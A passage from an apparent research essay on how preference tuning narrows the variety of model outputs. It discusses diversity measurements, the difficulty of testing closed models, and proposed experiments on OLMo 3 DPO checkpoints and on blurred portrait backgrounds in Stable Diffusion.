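These results are compatible. Suppose an SFT model writes 12 valid programs out of 32, and they do 9 different things. A preference-tuned model writes 28 valid programs that do 14 different things. The second model produces more distinct programs, but half of its valid programs are repeats, compared with a quarter of the first model's. Some of the extra repeats arise because there are more chances for a match among 28 programs than among 12. Shypula and colleagues therefore compared programs in pairs, which makes the result less dependent on how many are valid.

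The researchers found a similar reversal in stories for 100 writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini judging both quality and difference. Preference-tuned models scored 2.4 standard deviations below SFT models on difference alone, but 1.5 standard deviations above them when the researchers multiplied the difference between two stories by the quality of each.

The weighted score suits a user who wants several good stories, but it can hide the narrowing that researchers looking for causes need to detect. Two stories with a quality of 0.5 each and a difference of 0.8 score 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20. If tuning raises the quality of each to 0.9 and halves the difference to 0.4, the score rises to 0.32. To see the narrowing, researchers should compare stories from the two models that received similar quality ratings. A judge with stylistic preferences could still distort the match, so human ratings of a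 sample would be a useful check.

### The limits of testing closed models

Most complaints about clichés concern commercial models, and outsiders can make few of these measurements on them. The developers don't publish checkpoints from between the training stages, and they keep the tuning data, the rewards and the value of β private. Outsiders can change only the prompt and sometimes the sampler settings.

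Even a request to change the temperature may have no effect. Parikh repeated the one-word questions at a temperature of 0, and 58 of 105 served models became noticeably more consistent. Parikh describes the other 47, which included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on, as ignoring the setting. The count of 47 may be too high, because a model counted as responding to the setting only if its share of distinct answers fell by at least five percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 already repeated itself so often that it could hardly have met that standard.

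Temperature made a large difference to some models that did respond to it. WizardLM-2 had been one of the most unusual models in the panel, with an average surprisal of 3.04 bits, but at a temperature of 0 it scored 0.94 and became the most conventional. Most of its originality had come from random sampling. If a model doesn't respond to temperature, nobody outside the company can measure the effect of random sampling this way. As a partial substitute, Parikh scored only each model's most frequent answer in each category. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the original.

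The same model can also behave differently depending on who runs it. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open model, scored 3.57 bits when Parikh ran it locally at reduced numerical precision and 1.90 bits through a commercial service. That gap is twice the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A small difference between two closed models could therefore come from how companies serve them.

### A small experiment on open checkpoints

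OLMo 3 is a good model for testing a text cliché because its developers have released its checkpoints and tuning data. The DPO stage for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model used about 260,000 comparisons. Researchers could search argumentative essays by humans and the model for "not X but Y" automatically, then check a sample of the matches from each by hand.

The first step needs no training. Each checkpoint would continue the openings of 200 human essays written before 2022, 20 times each, for 500 words at a temperature of 1. Even the base model can do this, and the rest of each original essay provides the human baseline. At a rate of 0.3 per 1,000 words, the resulting two million words per checkpoint would contain about 600 uses of the frame, enough to detect changes far smaller than a sixfold rise. Testing the tuned checkpoints with and without the chat template would show how much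 the template contributes. The researchers could also compare the probabilities the base model gives to matched sentences with and without the contrast.

If the rate rises mainly at DPO, the researchers would go back to the SFT checkpoint and repeat that stage in four ways:

1. With all the comparisons and the original β.
2. Without the comparisons in which one answer uses the frame more than the other.
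3. Without an equal number of other comparisons, matched for length.
4. With all the comparisons and a β five times as large.

A low rate in the second run but not the third would show that the comparisons themselves reward the frame. If the rate stays high in the second run, and the larger β lowers it while making the essays' arguments more varied, a general concentration of the output becomes a more likely cause. If the larger β lowers the rate without making the arguments more varied, the cause is more likely some other rewarded trait. Recording the loss on held-out comparisons throughout each run would reveal overfitting. Each run needs at least one repeat with a different random seed to show how much the rate varies by chance. A GPT model judged some of OLMo's comparisons, so a reward found in them may not reflect human taste.

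If the rate rises at SFT instead, the same design works with demonstrations in place of comparisons, as in Parikh's proposed test for "serendipity".

For images, the blurred background in portraits is a good cliché to test, because guidance, aesthetic selection and aesthetic rewards could all produce it. The researchers could start with an open model that has had no preference tuning, such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, and make three versions. They would fine-tune version A on randomly chosen portrait photographs and version B on the same number of portraits picked by an aesthetic scorer. Version C would be a copy of A, tuned further to raise the scorer's ratings of its pictures. Each version would make ten pictures for each of 60 prompts at guidance strengths of 1, 3 and 7.5, using the same starting noise throughout.

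To count the blurred backgrounds, the researchers could ask GPT-4o about each picture, as Rassin and colleagues did. Its answers matched the majority of human raters on 90% of 1,000 images, though its answers about blur would need to be checked separately. Labelling 600 pictures cost about $0.75, so all 5,400 would cost about $7. The researchers should report the share of blurred pictures directly, because the entropy score is the same whether a model blurs 20% of its portraits or 80%. Standard image measures are a poor substitute, because in Rassin and colleagues' tests the Fréchet Inception Distance and recall correlated only weakly (−0.20 to 0.12) with how far a model's pictures differed from its training pictures in attributes such as shape.

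If guidance causes the blur, version A should blur backgrounds about as often as they are blurred in its training photographs when the guidance strength is 1, and more often as the strength increases. If aesthetic selection causes it, the blur should already appear in version B at a strength of 1, about as often as in the selected photographs. If the reward causes it, version C should blur more backgrounds than A at the same guidance strength. If C's poses, clothing and settings also became more alike, that would indicate mode collapse.

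To check for overfitting, the researchers would save copies of each version during training and see whether the blur becomes more common in the generated images than in the training photographs only after the held-out loss starts to rise. They would also search the training photographs for near-copies of the generated images. They can keep the noise schedule fixed, because testing another would require much more training and the schedule's known flaw affected brightness, which isn't obviously connected to blur.
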